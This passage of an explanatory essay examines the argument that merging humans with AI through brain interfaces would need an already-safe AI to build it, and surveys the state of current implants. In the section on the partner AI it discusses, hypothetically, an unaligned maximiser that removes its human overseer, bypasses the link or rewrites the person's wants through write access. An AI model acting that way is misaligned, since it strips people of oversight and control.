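# The circularity objection to merging humans with AI: must the AI that builds the brain interface already be safe?

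## What merging with AI means and what it is meant to prevent

Merging with AI is the proposal to link human brains to artificial intelligence so closely that person and machine think and act as one system. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who started the brain-implant company Neuralink with this aim. Advocates expect AI to surpass people at most kinds of thinking, and they hope that an AI that people were part of would neither overpower them nor leave them behind. The circularity objection is that if people need very capable AI to build the link, they have to trust that AI before the link can protect them. Merging would then come too late if the AI is unsafe, and would be unnecessary as a safeguard if it is safe.

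### Reading the brain and writing to it

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no consensus on a definition, and its report *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) covers only systems that let a person control an outside device with brain signals. It excludes equipment that stimulates the brain, which some definitions include. The broader definition is more useful for discussing merging, because a person who could send thoughts to an AI but receive nothing back would hardly have merged with it.

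A brain interface reads through sensors in a cap, or electrodes that a surgeon has placed on or in the brain, which pick up activity while the user imagines an action. Software works out which action the user had in mind, and a cursor or robotic arm carries it out. To write, an implant sends electrical signals into the tissue and changes what the neurons do, as in the devices that reduce tremor in Parkinson's disease. GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 people have received implants that write, while fewer than 70 had used the kind that decodes intentions by September 2024. The larger number is not a measure of progress toward merging, because the pulses that reduce tremor don't carry thoughts.

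The two kinds of access also carry different risks, because read access can expose a person's mental activity, while write access lets whoever controls the device change it.

Bandwidth is the amount of usable information that an interface carries per second in each direction. Engineers measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites figures of about 39 bits per second for speech, in all 17 languages of one comparison and however fast the speakers talk, and 28 to 45 for reading. It also cites an estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second while a person's whole behaviour puts out about 10, though other researchers contest the figure of 10.

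According to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), Neuralink's electrodes produce about 200 megabits of raw data per second, and the implant's radio can send out about 1 megabit per second. That is some 25,000 times the rate of speech, but the comparison is a poor one because much of what an electrode picks up is noise or activity unrelated to what the person means. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the capacity of the device, the neural information that software can decode, and the input and output that the person actually confirms or authorises. These quantities may grow at quite different rates. An argument for merging needs evidence of growth in the last of them, and the number of electrodes does not provide that evidence.

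An aligned AI reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, even when nobody checks. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the pace of science and the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. It need not resemble a human mind, because the term refers to its effects. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed software copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Merging instead keeps the biological brain and attaches something to it.

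### The fear behind the proposal

The fullest statement of Musk's reasoning is *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, which Tim Urban published on Wait But Why in April 2017 after interviewing Musk and the Neuralink team. Urban had already written long illustrated explainers about Musk's other companies. GeekWire, which called the piece a 36,000-word white paper, reported at the time that Musk had turned to Urban to explain the venture.

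Musk told Urban that AI would obviously far surpass human intelligence. The two dangers he saw after that were a small group of people monopolising the power of AI and the AI itself going rogue. Urban compared the second danger to how people treat other animals. People have power over animals because they are cleverer, and they mostly harm them without hatred, because the animals are useful or in the way.

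A milder version of the worry involves no attack. Musk said that without some form of merging, people would be left behind and "effectively useless", or like a pet, such as a house cat, and that the house cat was a good outcome.

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, argued in his essay *The Merge* that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so everyone should want a single team. He thought a merge was probably the best case available. The philosopher Robert Long (2021) quotes the central passage of Altman's argument in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*.

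Loss of control and loss of relevance are separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Even if an AI obeyed its developers perfectly, it could leave everyone else without work or bargaining power. An AI that pursued its own goals could be dangerous well before it outperformed people at everything.

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) expresses the fear of irrelevance as a simple model. Human processing capacity stays fixed at H, while AI ability starts below H and grows exponentially, A(t) = A(0)·eᵏᵗ, with k > 0. The two are equal when t = (1/k)·ln(H/A(0)). After that, people can keep up only by adding capacity from outside the natural brain, and an interface is one possible way to do so. AI is certain to overtake humans in this model only because Kitamura assumes that its ability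 grows exponentially while human capacity stays constant. The model also reduces ability to one number and has no variable for the AI's goals, so it can't show whether an AI that overtook humans would be hostile.

### Musk's third layer

Musk starts from the claim that people are already cyborgs, because someone with a phone and a laptop can do things that no president could do twenty years earlier. He thinks the connection between person and device limits what the two can do together. People get information out by speaking or by moving two thumbs over a screen, and Musk wanted a neural interface to improve on that "by many orders of magnitude". Urban compares bandwidth to the width of a straw used to drink a milkshake. Computers have a giant pipe, while typing is like drinking through a syringe needle.

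The interface would then give the brain a third layer. In the simplified anatomy that Urban and Musk use, the first layer is the limbic system, which produces hunger, fear and other drives, and the second is the cortex, which reasons and plans. Musk called the addition a "digital tertiary layer", which Urban took to mean two things. The plainer meaning is that the devices people now carry in their pockets would move inside the skull. The other is that an AI would work through this hardware, and the owner would experience the AI's activity as their own thinking. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," Musk said.

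Urban explained the idea by comparing it to how people talk about their own brains. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Similarly, a person whose AI had just solved a problem would say "I got it". If the AI disagreed with a plan, the disagreement would feel like ordinary indecision.

Musk's argument that merging would make AI safer depends on bandwidth. He argued that over a slow connection the integration would be weak and the AI would go ahead by itself, and that the more separate it was, the more likely it would be to turn on people. Over a fast enough connection, the AI would no longer be something "other" and would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system. Musk also hoped that everyone who wanted such an extension could have one, and that billions of human-AI "symbiotes" would decide about the future together. The reasoning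 was that a single Superman with a bad character would be a menace, but if everyone on the planet were Superman, the others could restrain him. In a 2016 interview, Musk had gone further and said that widespread merging would "solve the control problem".

The political hope depends on the claim about safety, because billions of merged people can check one another only if each person, and not the attached AI, decides what to do. If the AI kept aims of its own, giving everyone a copy would spread those aims around the world, and the number of human partners would be no protection. Musk bases his claim that the AI would share its partner's aims on the comparison with the limbic system, and little else in the interview supports it.

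The idea of being the AI, as opposed to talking to it, made sense to Urban one night but no longer did the next day, when he tried to explain it to a friend. He also pointed out to Musk that a computer would still think vastly faster than the brain it was attached to. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem and called the plan "directionally correct". Earlier in the essay, Urban worried that a hacker who could write to a person's brain might change that person's vote or identity without the victim ever knowing. That worry also applies to the third layer, because bad suggestions from an AI are hard to notice when they feel like one's own thoughts.

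### Three uses of an interface

People who say that brain interfaces will help with AI may mean quite different things. Long sorts them into three groups, using a division from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

*Enhancement* means making people more capable. His example is an experiment in which a neural prosthesis let rats perceive infrared light, which they normally can't see. An enhanced person might do better research, on AI safety or anything else, without AI being part of their mind.

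Musk and Altman have proposed *merging* humans with AI, as in Musk's "AI-human symbiote." Long writes that it is unclear what such proposals mean, and that merging seems quite unpopular as an alignment strategy among people who work on AI safety.

*Alignment aid* means using brain data to improve how developers train AI to do what people want. In some training methods, a person judges the AI's output and the AI learns from the verdict. A yes or no carries very little information, but a recording of the judge's brain activity might show how strongly they approved and what troubled them, if someone had first trained software to recognise such reactions. Long leaves open whether this would work better than asking the judge for a score from one to ten.

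Some of these uses need more advanced technology than others. Long assumes that alignment aid needs only read access, and thinks that existing devices worn outside the skull might be enough for it. Enhancement and merging also need write access. Merging promises the most as a safeguard, but it is also among the furthest off, because Long expects that it, like any large enhancement, would require breakthroughs in implantation techniques and materials.

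### The missing mechanism

A few months before Long, the pseudonymous writer niplav complained in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (August 2021) that the promise had no worked-out mechanism behind it. niplav had searched the internet and asked two online communities for an account of how interfaces would make AI go well, and found none that was good enough. After a reader pointed to Urban's essay, niplav added a discussion of it but remained unconvinced, finding it "worrying that a complete company has been built on a vision" with no clear path to success. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, but the complaint hardly requires any, since a single clear account would answer it. In 2023, a reply to the forum question *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* made the same complaint, calling merging "under-defined".

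In the absence of such an account niplav tried to construct one, and came up with several things that merging could mean:

- The human supplies values. The AI presents possible outcomes, the interface registers how desirable the person finds each of them, and the AI looks for ways to bring about the favourites.
- The human supplies some of the thinking. If long-term planning is where an AI is most likely to go astray, a person with an interface could do that part and leave short-term planning to the machine.
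- The human supplies decisions, by overriding what the AI is about to do. An AI with other aims would then have a reason to get rid of the override.

Each of these at least specifies what the interface would transmit, but none obviously requires a connection to the brain. A person can rate outcomes, draw up plans or press a stop button at a keyboard, and niplav concludes that most talk of merging comes down to faster interaction between people and computers. Faster interaction is useful, but it becomes a weaker safeguard as AI improves. If an interface makes a human supervisor twice as effective and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the supervisor is no better off than before.

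niplav also rejects the comparison with the limbic system, on the ground that the limbic system is not a cleverer optimiser than the cortex with different goals. This is slightly off target, because in Musk's version the AI takes the part of the cortex. The difficulty survives the correction. Limbic system and cortex evolved together in one body and live or die with it. An AI that a company has trained in a data centre has no such history with the brain it joins, and a fast connection would not provide one.

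The circularity objection applies to merging in the strong sense, which means a link that can read from and write to the brain, with enough bandwidth for person and AI to work as one system. Advocates offer this kind of merging as protection against AI that people cannot otherwise control. The objection does not apply to looser senses, such as Musk's remark that phone owners are already cyborgs, or Altman's suggestion that a merge might consist of everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot. It has less force against alignment aid, which may need only existing headsets, and against modest kinds of enhancement.

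A link in the strong sense would be very hard to engineer. Urban wrote in 2017 that people would certainly not be the ones to decipher the signals of millions of neurons, and that this would take a big leap in machine learning. Musk wanted the merged interface to be ready before digital superintelligence had advanced too far. What follows if only advanced AI can build the interface?

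## The objection set out premise by premise

Carl Shulman stated the objection briefly in 2020, replying to a post about how brain interfaces could help totalitarian governments on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He said that he and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, had looked at the topic every few years in unpublished work. He thought it "quite dubious" to try to create aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) through an interface, since this "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". If people wanted an interface in the long term, he added, the aligned AI could provide it. A reader later quoted the remark under niplav's essay, and niplav thought it especially relevant.

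Shulman's sentence contains two arguments about different AIs. One is about the AI "to link with", the partner AI at the other end of the connection. The other is about the AI that could provide the interface, the builder AI, which does the research and engineering. One system might do both jobs, but a company could also use one model to design the electrodes and connect its customers to another. In that case, evidence that the builder is harmless would not be evidence about the partner.

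Shulman's remark about the builder is also weaker than the circularity objection needs, because an aligned AI might be able to supply an interface even if human engineers could have made one without it. Elsewhere in the comment, he guessed that AGI would arrive before interfaces capable of thorough mind-reading and control, partly because experiments on the brain are so difficult. Even if he is right about the order, the interface may not depend on the AI.

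### The partner AI

niplav works out the argument about the partner more fully, and assumes that the AI is a maximiser, meaning a system that always chooses whatever scores highest by its own measure of success. Suppose that an interface joins such a system to a person with different aims, and that the person can change its actions, goals or plans. Sooner or later the person will stop the AI from doing what scores highest. The AI would score better without them, so it has a reason to remove them.

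This reasoning doesn't depend on the AI's particular final goal, because an aim like this one helps with almost any goal, much as money helps people with very different plans. Researchers call such aims "instrumentally convergent". The AI could achieve this one without killing anyone, by cutting the connection or routing its decisions around the person. With write access, it might also change what the person wants until they stopped objecting.

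niplav concludes that merging can help with alignment only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a maximiser. How to specify exactly what a capable AI would be if it were not a maximiser is, in niplav's view, an open problem. If the AI is already aligned, using an interface to align it is "trivial". And most arguments for the usefulness of interfaces assume that the AI is not aligned, so their advocates begin with the very case in which the partner has a reason to get rid of the human.

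How strong that reason is depends on more than the difference in aims. Let I be what the AI expects to lose, by its own measure, through the person's interference. Let C be what the person contributes to its goals, and R the cost and risk of removing them. The AI gains from removal when

I > C + R.

niplav's argument is about I. A person could be quite safe beside an unaligned AI for as long as C and R were large, but neither gives much support to merging. C shrinks as the AI learns to do what the person does. If people handled the long-term planning, as in one of niplav's own suggestions, they would be protected only until the AI could plan as well as they could. People can raise R by monitoring the AI and keeping it away from important systems, and they don't need a brain implant for that.

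Merging would have to reduce I, which it could do if the AI came to share the person's aims. Musk's comparison with the limbic system amounts to a hope that this would happen. More bandwidth alone could increase I, because if a faster link gave the person more effective control over an AI with other aims, that AI would have more to lose.

One reader of niplav's essay suggested connecting human brains to each other, with narrow AI (AI built for a single job) translating between them. This would not link anyone to a system with plans of its own, so niplav's argument hardly applies. But someone would still have to work out how to translate between two brains and build the hardware, and if that takes advanced AI, the argument about the builder still applies.

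### The builder AI

The argument about the builder has four premises and a conclusion:

1. *Dependency premise.* People will build an interface good enough for merging only with the help of advanced AI.
2. *Trust premise.* People can rely on that interface only if the builder AI is already safe.
3. *Redundancy premise.* If the builder AI is safe, people no longer need merging as a safeguard.
4. *Lateness premise.* If the builder AI is unsafe, the danger arrives before the interface does.
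5. *Conclusion.* Merging is either unneeded as a safeguard or too late to be one.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction from separate remarks by several people. It is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. To see why, suppose that merging works as a safeguard. Then the interface exists, people need it, it has come in time, and they can rely on it. By the dependency premise, an advanced AI helped to build it, and that AI was either safe or unsafe.

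If the builder was safe, the redundancy premise implies that people did not need merging, which contradicts the supposition. If the builder was unsafe, the lateness premise implies that the danger came before the interface, so the interface was not in time, which also contradicts the supposition. These are the only two cases as long as "safe" keeps one meaning throughout.

The proof never used the trust premise. That premise gives a second reason for rejecting merging when the builder is unsafe: even if the interface did arrive in time, people could not rely on it. An advocate who refutes only the lateness premise therefore still has to deal with the trust premise, and the reverse is also true. The redundancy premise has no such backup, so the whole case about a safe builder depends on it. A merging plan can escape the argument in any of these ways:

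- People build the interface without advanced AI.
- Merging protects people from some danger that a safe builder leaves in place.
- An unsafe builder produces an interface that is both early enough and reliable.

The closest thing to the full argument appears in the discussion of *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post. *We have to Upgrade* argues that humans have no good future unless they become superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than the ablest people. It treats the work of companies such as Neuralink as a step in that direction, but predicts that people will lose control of AI before the upgrade is ready. It suggests that AGI that is good at science and "aligned long enough to help us" might speed up the upgrade. Since the author also thinks alignment will be very hard and probably unstable, this part of the plan relies on a system behaving well for a while even though the author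 doesn't expect it to stay safe.

One commenter on the post thought upgrades were almost impossible on the author's timescale. The commenter could imagine them in as little as thirty years if technology and medicine changed radically, but expected nearly all such futures to be ones "in which we already developed artificial superintelligence and it didn't kill us". This is close to the dependency premise and places the danger before the upgrade. It doesn't include the redundancy premise, because people who survived one superintelligence might still need protection from the next.

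In a second comment on the same post, *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), Shulman applied the two cases to the AI partner. He wrote that people shouldn't give an advanced AI access to their brains if they don't trust it, while an AI that was trying to help would understand them very well through speech. He thought the bottleneck was the speed of human thought, not the bandwidth of communication. He objected to interfaces as a direct tool for alignment, but allowed that they might be useful for other things, such as verifying a treaty.

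A supporter of enhancement can accept a condition very like the lateness premise. The forum essay *Biological superintelligence* includes brain implants among several possible routes to a more intelligent human brain, and claims that enhanced brains would solve AI safety by avoiding the alignment problem altogether, provided that they come before AGI. If developing the implants requires AGI, they cannot meet that condition. If a less capable AI is enough, the plan remains possible, so the objection depends largely on what "advanced" means in the dependency premise.

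### A practical circle

Merging plans are circular in the order of the work, because people want the interface so that they can be safe from AI, but they first need a safe AI to build it. This differs from a circular argument, which assumes what it is supposed to prove. People can describe a merging plan without contradicting themselves, and if a safe and capable AI already existed, it could perhaps carry the plan out.

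Suppose a shopkeeper suspects the only locksmith in town of being a burglar and wants a new lock to keep him out. If the locksmith is honest, the shopkeeper doesn't need protection from him. If he is a thief, he can keep a copy of the key or rob the shop before he fits the lock. It makes sense to want a lock, but the shopkeeper can't get this protection from this locksmith.

The shopkeeper might still order a lock from another town, or find someone else qualified to inspect the work. There may also be other burglars, so a lock could be worth having even if the locksmith is honest. The objection to merging might be answered in similar ways. Human engineers might build the interface themselves, independent experts might be able to check an AI's design, and people might still be exposed to AI from other developers even if the AI that builds the interface is safe.

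People can also sometimes escape a practical circle in stages, by starting with a small amount of what is missing and using it to produce more. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith discusses a comparable problem. People would like AI to help them learn how to align AI, but they would then be relying on systems whose alignment is in question. Carlsmith is most optimistic about starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. If that succeeds, AI can do a huge amount of this research, and people can use the results to automate the rest more safely.

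A merging plan could proceed in stages. A limited AI whose work people can check would help build a modest interface, the interface would help people supervise a stronger AI, and the stronger AI would design a better interface. Let tₙ be the trust in AI that people need for stage n, and yₙ the trust they are justified in having once that stage is complete. The plan works if people have t₁ at the start and each completed stage justifies enough trust for the next (yₙ ≥ tₙ₊₁).

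The difficulty is in yₙ. Carlsmith's stages produce alignment research, which bears directly on whether people can trust the next system, while an interface produces better communication, or perhaps a more capable supervisor. Advocates would have to show that these benefits improve people's grounds for trust at least as quickly as the next AI raises the trust required.

### Three meanings of "safe"

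The proof works only if "safe" means the same thing in every premise. In ordinary use, the word can refer to the job an AI is doing, everything the AI could do, or the state of the whole world.

A builder is *safe for this task* if the interface it designs does what it should and contains nothing harmful. The trust premise is then almost trivially true, since people can hardly rely on an implant that an AI designed badly or sabotaged. But the redundancy premise fails, because an AI may design an excellent electrode while every danger that made Musk want one remains.

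*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows for a builder of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the leading AI companies to kill everyone if they continue, but they think "carefully targeted biotech-focused AI" might speed up work on making humans more intelligent. They evidently don't think every AI useful for biology has to be safe in every other respect.

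Good motives are not enough for safety in this sense. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out that an aligned AI can be too stupid to succeed. An aligned builder could therefore injure the patient by mistake. A simple design program, by contrast, might produce a good implant without having any aims worth worrying about.

A builder is *safe at its level of capability* if it would not cause serious harm in any situation, even one where it could get away with it. Good work on electrodes is poor evidence of this, because designing them may never give the AI an opportunity to cause serious harm. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains that people can't directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, because testing it where it could do serious harm would be reckless. Researchers have to study substitutes such as honesty.

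Writing about the alignment problem, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve a deep problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be "smart enough to be dangerous". If building a brain interface is just as hard, the AI that builds it will have to be safe even though it is capable enough to be dangerous. But if most of the work is solving many ordinary engineering problems, a less capable AI may be enough.

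The lateness premise is most plausible with this meaning, since an unsafe and highly capable builder would already exist while it was still working on the interface. But a dangerous AI can exist for some time before it does damage, and the premise holds only if the danger arrives while the AI is still working on the interface. The redundancy premise is also fairly plausible, but only for the builder and for systems no more capable than it is. It doesn't cover more capable AIs that the same developer or another builds later.

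The *world is safe from all AI* if no system from any developer threatens people, now or later. People would then not need merging to protect them from a hostile AI, although they might still want it to avoid being like house cats to AI, as Musk puts it. On this definition, the trust premise is far too strong, because a patient can rely on an implant without first making sure that no one will ever build a dangerous AI. The lateness premise fails too, since the only threat might be a system that no one will build for another twenty years, which could leave plenty of time for an interface.

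Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the world would still be in danger if AIs less intelligent than humans made it possible, without doing any harm, to raise human intelligence well past Einstein's. They argue that the enhanced researchers probably couldn't solve alignment quickly enough if companies were still racing to build superintelligence, so the race would have to stop anyway.

A careless version of the circularity objection switches between these meanings of "safe". It begins with the reasonable claim that the builder must be safe enough to design an implant and ends up describing a world in which no AI is dangerous. The version worth testing uses "safe" to mean "safe at its level of capability" throughout, and leaves open whether people with a safe builder would still need protection from later systems. A defender of the objection might reply that the safe builder could help people deal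 with those systems better than merging would. That reply needs separate evidence, because it doesn't follow from the builder's being safe.

### What to ask of a merging plan

The order of these questions matters, because an answer to one can make some of the others unnecessary.

1. Which danger should the link reduce, loss of control or loss of relevance, and which AI does it come from?
2. What will the brain be connected to? If the partner could have aims of its own, the plan has to explain why it wouldn't remove the person or change their mind for them. If the explanation is that the partner is already aligned, what does the link add?
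3. How capable an AI does it take to build the interface? If people can do it without advanced AI, the argument about the builder does not apply, and questions 4 and 6 can be skipped.
4. In which sense must the builder be safe, and can anyone check its work without having to trust it?
5. Would enough people have the interface before any AI became dangerous? This includes AIs that had no part in building it.
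6. If the builder does turn out to be safe, which danger remains? The plan should also explain why merging is a better response to that danger than some other use of the same AI.
7. Once the link is working, which decisions does the person still make?

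## How advanced an AI the interface requires

Whether the dependency premise holds depends on how much help people need from AI to build the interface. "Help" could mean a program that filters noise out of a recording, or a machine that invents the whole device. Four levels of AI cover most of that range:

- *Ordinary software* runs machines and does calculations that engineers have specified.
- *Narrow models* learn a single job from data, such as turning brain signals into letters.
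- *Supervised research agents* plan and carry out many steps of a project, while people choose the question and judge the result.
- *Autonomous research AI* picks its own questions and reaches reliable answers alone.

The circularity objection is strong if building the interface requires AI that can do research autonomously, because a system that capable might be dangerous before it had designed any part of the interface. The objection barely applies if narrow models are enough. Software that turns brain signals into letters doesn't make plans, so nobody has to solve alignment before using it.

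### What implants can do today

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support a later request to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational and that the company had more than 30 participants by then. It had 21 in January, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

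Neuralink measures how much information its participants convey by controlling a cursor. People with working hands send 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and several participants have exceeded that. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, in a statement quoted by the news site ETV Bharat (2026). The company says this is better than most able-bodied people manage, but nobody has independently checked the comparison. Some participants have also typed 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and a newer trial aims to restore speech at 140 words per minute, a conversational pace.

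The record for cursor control is less than a third of the 39 bits per second that speech carries, though the ratio is rough because cursor tasks and speech are measured differently. Even so, cursor control is still far short of the interface Musk wanted, which would be orders of magnitude faster than talking or typing.

University researchers have reached similar speeds. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a trial in which one participant typed 22 words per minute at home and got 1.6% of the words wrong. An earlier system decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute but got 23.8% of the words wrong, which leaves about 47 correct words per minute. The implant company Paradromics points out in its *Clinical Study* that a high word rate doesn't rule out a long delay between the attempt and the output. It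 reports more than 200 bits per second from its own implant with a delay of 56 milliseconds, but this is a benchmark of the device and doesn't show that a patient could communicate at that rate.

### The part AI already plays

All these systems depend on narrow models to decode what the electrodes record. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes how the 62-word speech system counts spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire, in windows of a small fraction of a second. A neural network converts the counts into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model turns those into a sentence. The typing system in the Brown trial also passes its letters through a predictive language model. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from word patterns the language model has learned, so the typing speed overstates how much information comes out of the brain.

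Researchers have begun to train larger decoders on many people's data. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Miller, Bouchard and colleagues (2025) trained one on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, and it improved performance on eight decoding tasks. Neuralink trained models on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. For some users, this cut calibration, in which the user shows the software what they mean, from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, engineers also moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of it unchanged, and it performed better than the second participant's existing decoder.

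Speed improved much less. The new cursor record is only 9% higher than the previous one, which Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, puts at 10.39 bits per second. On this evidence, better decoding makes an implant far more convenient but does not turn a thousand electrodes into the kind of link Musk described.

Narrow models can also decode brain signals recorded from outside the skull. Meta used a scanner to record the magnetic fields of nine volunteers' brains for ten hours each while they typed, then fine-tuned large language models on the recordings. Large language models are general systems, but here they were used only to work out the typed sentences, not to research how to build a better interface.

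### How much more merging would take

Nobody knows how many connections merging needs, and the proposed targets differ by a factor of hundreds. The BRAIN Initiative, an American research programme, once aimed to record from a million neurons at once. Neuralink's clinical implant has 1,024 electrodes, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, so at about one neuron per electrode, that target is about a thousand times what the implant can record. A 2026 sequence of posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, proposes a few hundred million connections, so that a device could exchange signals with the brain the way parts of the brain do with each other. Three hundred million would be roughly 300,000 times the number Neuralink's implant has now.

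Precision Neuroscience rejects this way of counting. The company makes thin films of up to 1,024 electrodes that lie on the surface of the brain. Its co-founder Benjamin Rapoport, quoted in Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026), calls the whole-brain interface "more fundamentally, a data milestone". Precision has combined recordings from 70 patients into an atlas. This may help software interpret a new patient's signals, but it doesn't give that patient more channels. Precision also has a commercial interest in a target that its films can reach.

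More connections might not improve human thinking at all. *Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022) suggests that neurons may already compute at close to their limit, or the brain may already have all the long-distance connections it can use. Shulman's view that the bottleneck is the speed of human thought is another reason to doubt that more connections would help. If they are right, an interface could meet any of these targets and still leave the person far behind the AI.

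Norman, who works on brain interfaces, expects electrode devices that could be in people within five years to have hundreds or thousands of channels, or tens of thousands at best. He cites an estimate by Stevenson and Kording that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. If that continued, going from N₀ neurons to N would take

T = 7.4 · log₂(N/N₀) years.

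Growing from 10,000 neurons, which Norman considers an optimistic starting point, to a million would take about 49 years, and reaching three hundred million would take 110. The formula assumes that nothing replaces the methods behind the trend. McGill reports on a personal blog that Neuralink plans far faster growth, from the 1,024 channels patients had at the time of the post to more than 3,000 by 2026 and 25,000 by 2028.

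### Within reach or decades away

The LessWrong sequence says that most of the technology for greatly enhancing human intelligence is already accessible, and criticizes the fact that nearly all the money goes to prosthetics. The enhancement is meant to produce people who can solve alignment, not to merge them with an AI, but it would need equally good hardware.

One proposal is to link human brains to each other. Software would first learn how a person's brain responds to sights and sensations from a virtual-reality headset and a haptic suit. It would then learn to predict what the person was about to say or write. Finally, two people would exchange thoughts through a shared translation model while they talked, correcting misunderstandings aloud until they needed fewer words. The author expects that after about four months the pair would communicate better this way than by speech.

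None of these steps requires more than narrow models. But the author gives the scheme only about a 55% chance of working even with suitable hardware, and some of the evidence is weaker than it first seemed. When a reader asked whether anyone had shown that software could predict speech seconds ahead, the author cited a study with 45% accuracy. The reader replied that the software in that study only had to choose among ten short phrases. The author agreed and admitted misreading how the decoder worked, but still expected much better results from higher resolution.

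The hardware is harder still. The author says that hundreds of millions of connections would need fibre-optic cables, an outside power supply and probably a pump to carry heat away from the skull, and would be very surprised if the FDA approved a permanent bundle of pipes and cables. "Accessible" therefore means that engineers might be able to build the interface from known principles, not that anyone has a working device.

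Others think the gap is much larger. A commenter in another forum discussion spent several years of graduate study in neuroscience on the idea of joining brains together and decided that it wasn't feasible before AGI. The commenter guessed that highly useful interfaces might take 50 to 80 years if progress toward AGI somehow stopped. A reader of *Biological superintelligence* said the general consensus is that interfaces good enough to extend the brain will probably not come before AGI, but had no citations to hand.

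The two sides disagree less about the dependency premise than they seem to. Merge Labs is a company that wants hundreds of millions to billions of connections, and the sequence's author estimates that its technology is at least ten years away with massive help from AI and thirty years away without it. The former neuroscience student expects 50 to 80 years without AGI. These are guesses about somewhat different devices, but both imply that people could eventually do the work without advanced AI, so the dependency premise is false on either view if taken literally. It is more defensible to claim that people need advanced AI to build the interface *soon*, but anyone who claims this has to say how soon, and which part of the work AI would speed up.

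### Which tasks need which AI

Neuralink's threads displace brain tissue, and a device with many more of them would do more damage. Neuroscientists use the term "butcher number" for the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. It is about 200 for the Utah array, a widely used grid of stiff needles, and about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a newer research probe. At either ratio, a device scaled up to the whole brain would destroy most of the neurons it was meant to record.

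Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes an alternative to wires. Surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record the new cells' activity, and light would send signals to them. Two of the twelve inventors founded another company in 2021, so the idea probably predates today's research agents. The patent doesn't prove that the method works in people, but it is evidence that human engineers can think of such alternatives.

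**Implantation.** A surgical robot inserts Neuralink's threads. In the company's first patient, many of them retracted, up to 85% by McGill's account. After engineers made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). That figure comes from Neuralink itself, but it suggests that ordinary engineering reduced a serious problem.

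Some implants for Parkinson's disease already adjust the stimulation they send to the brain. As *Superintelligence, Superintimate* explains, they track a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that is linked to the symptoms, and a learning algorithm works out which voltage or frequency suits the patient. Merging with an AI would take more than adjusting a few settings in response to one rhythm. The person would have to receive ideas in a form the brain could use, and nobody knows what such a signal would look like. The LessWrong author thinks that in about half of the possible cases, thought-sharing could work without further breakthroughs in neuroscience.

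Testing an interface requires people who have one. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man who had lost his speech. None of the engineers has an implant, so they can't feel whether a design is good. Working next to him let them complete exchanges in a few hours that usually take weeks. AI could write the software faster, but it couldn't supply his reactions or do much to shorten trials.

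The table compares decoding and these other tasks across the four levels of AI. A dash means that no person or company above reports using that level for the task or asks for it.

| Task | Ordinary software | Narrow models | Supervised research agents | Autonomous research AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and materials | In use; enough in about 30 years, by the LessWrong estimate | – | Possibly enough to finish in about 10 years | Possibly needed to finish in about 10 years |
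| Implantation | In use, with a surgical robot | – | – | – |
| Decoding signals | In use for recording | In use; said to be enough with more data and channels | – | – |
| Writing signals the brain can use | In use for fixed stimulation | In use for symptoms; about even odds of being enough for thoughts | Possibly needed if neuroscience requires a breakthrough | Possibly needed if neuroscience requires a breakthrough |
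| Trials and mass production | In use; people and regulators set the pace | – | – | – |

The entries about research AI are uncertain because "massive" help might come from a thousand supervised agents, or it might require one system that understands the brain better than any neuroscientist. The dependency premise is a much bigger obstacle to merging in the second case.

### What research agents can do

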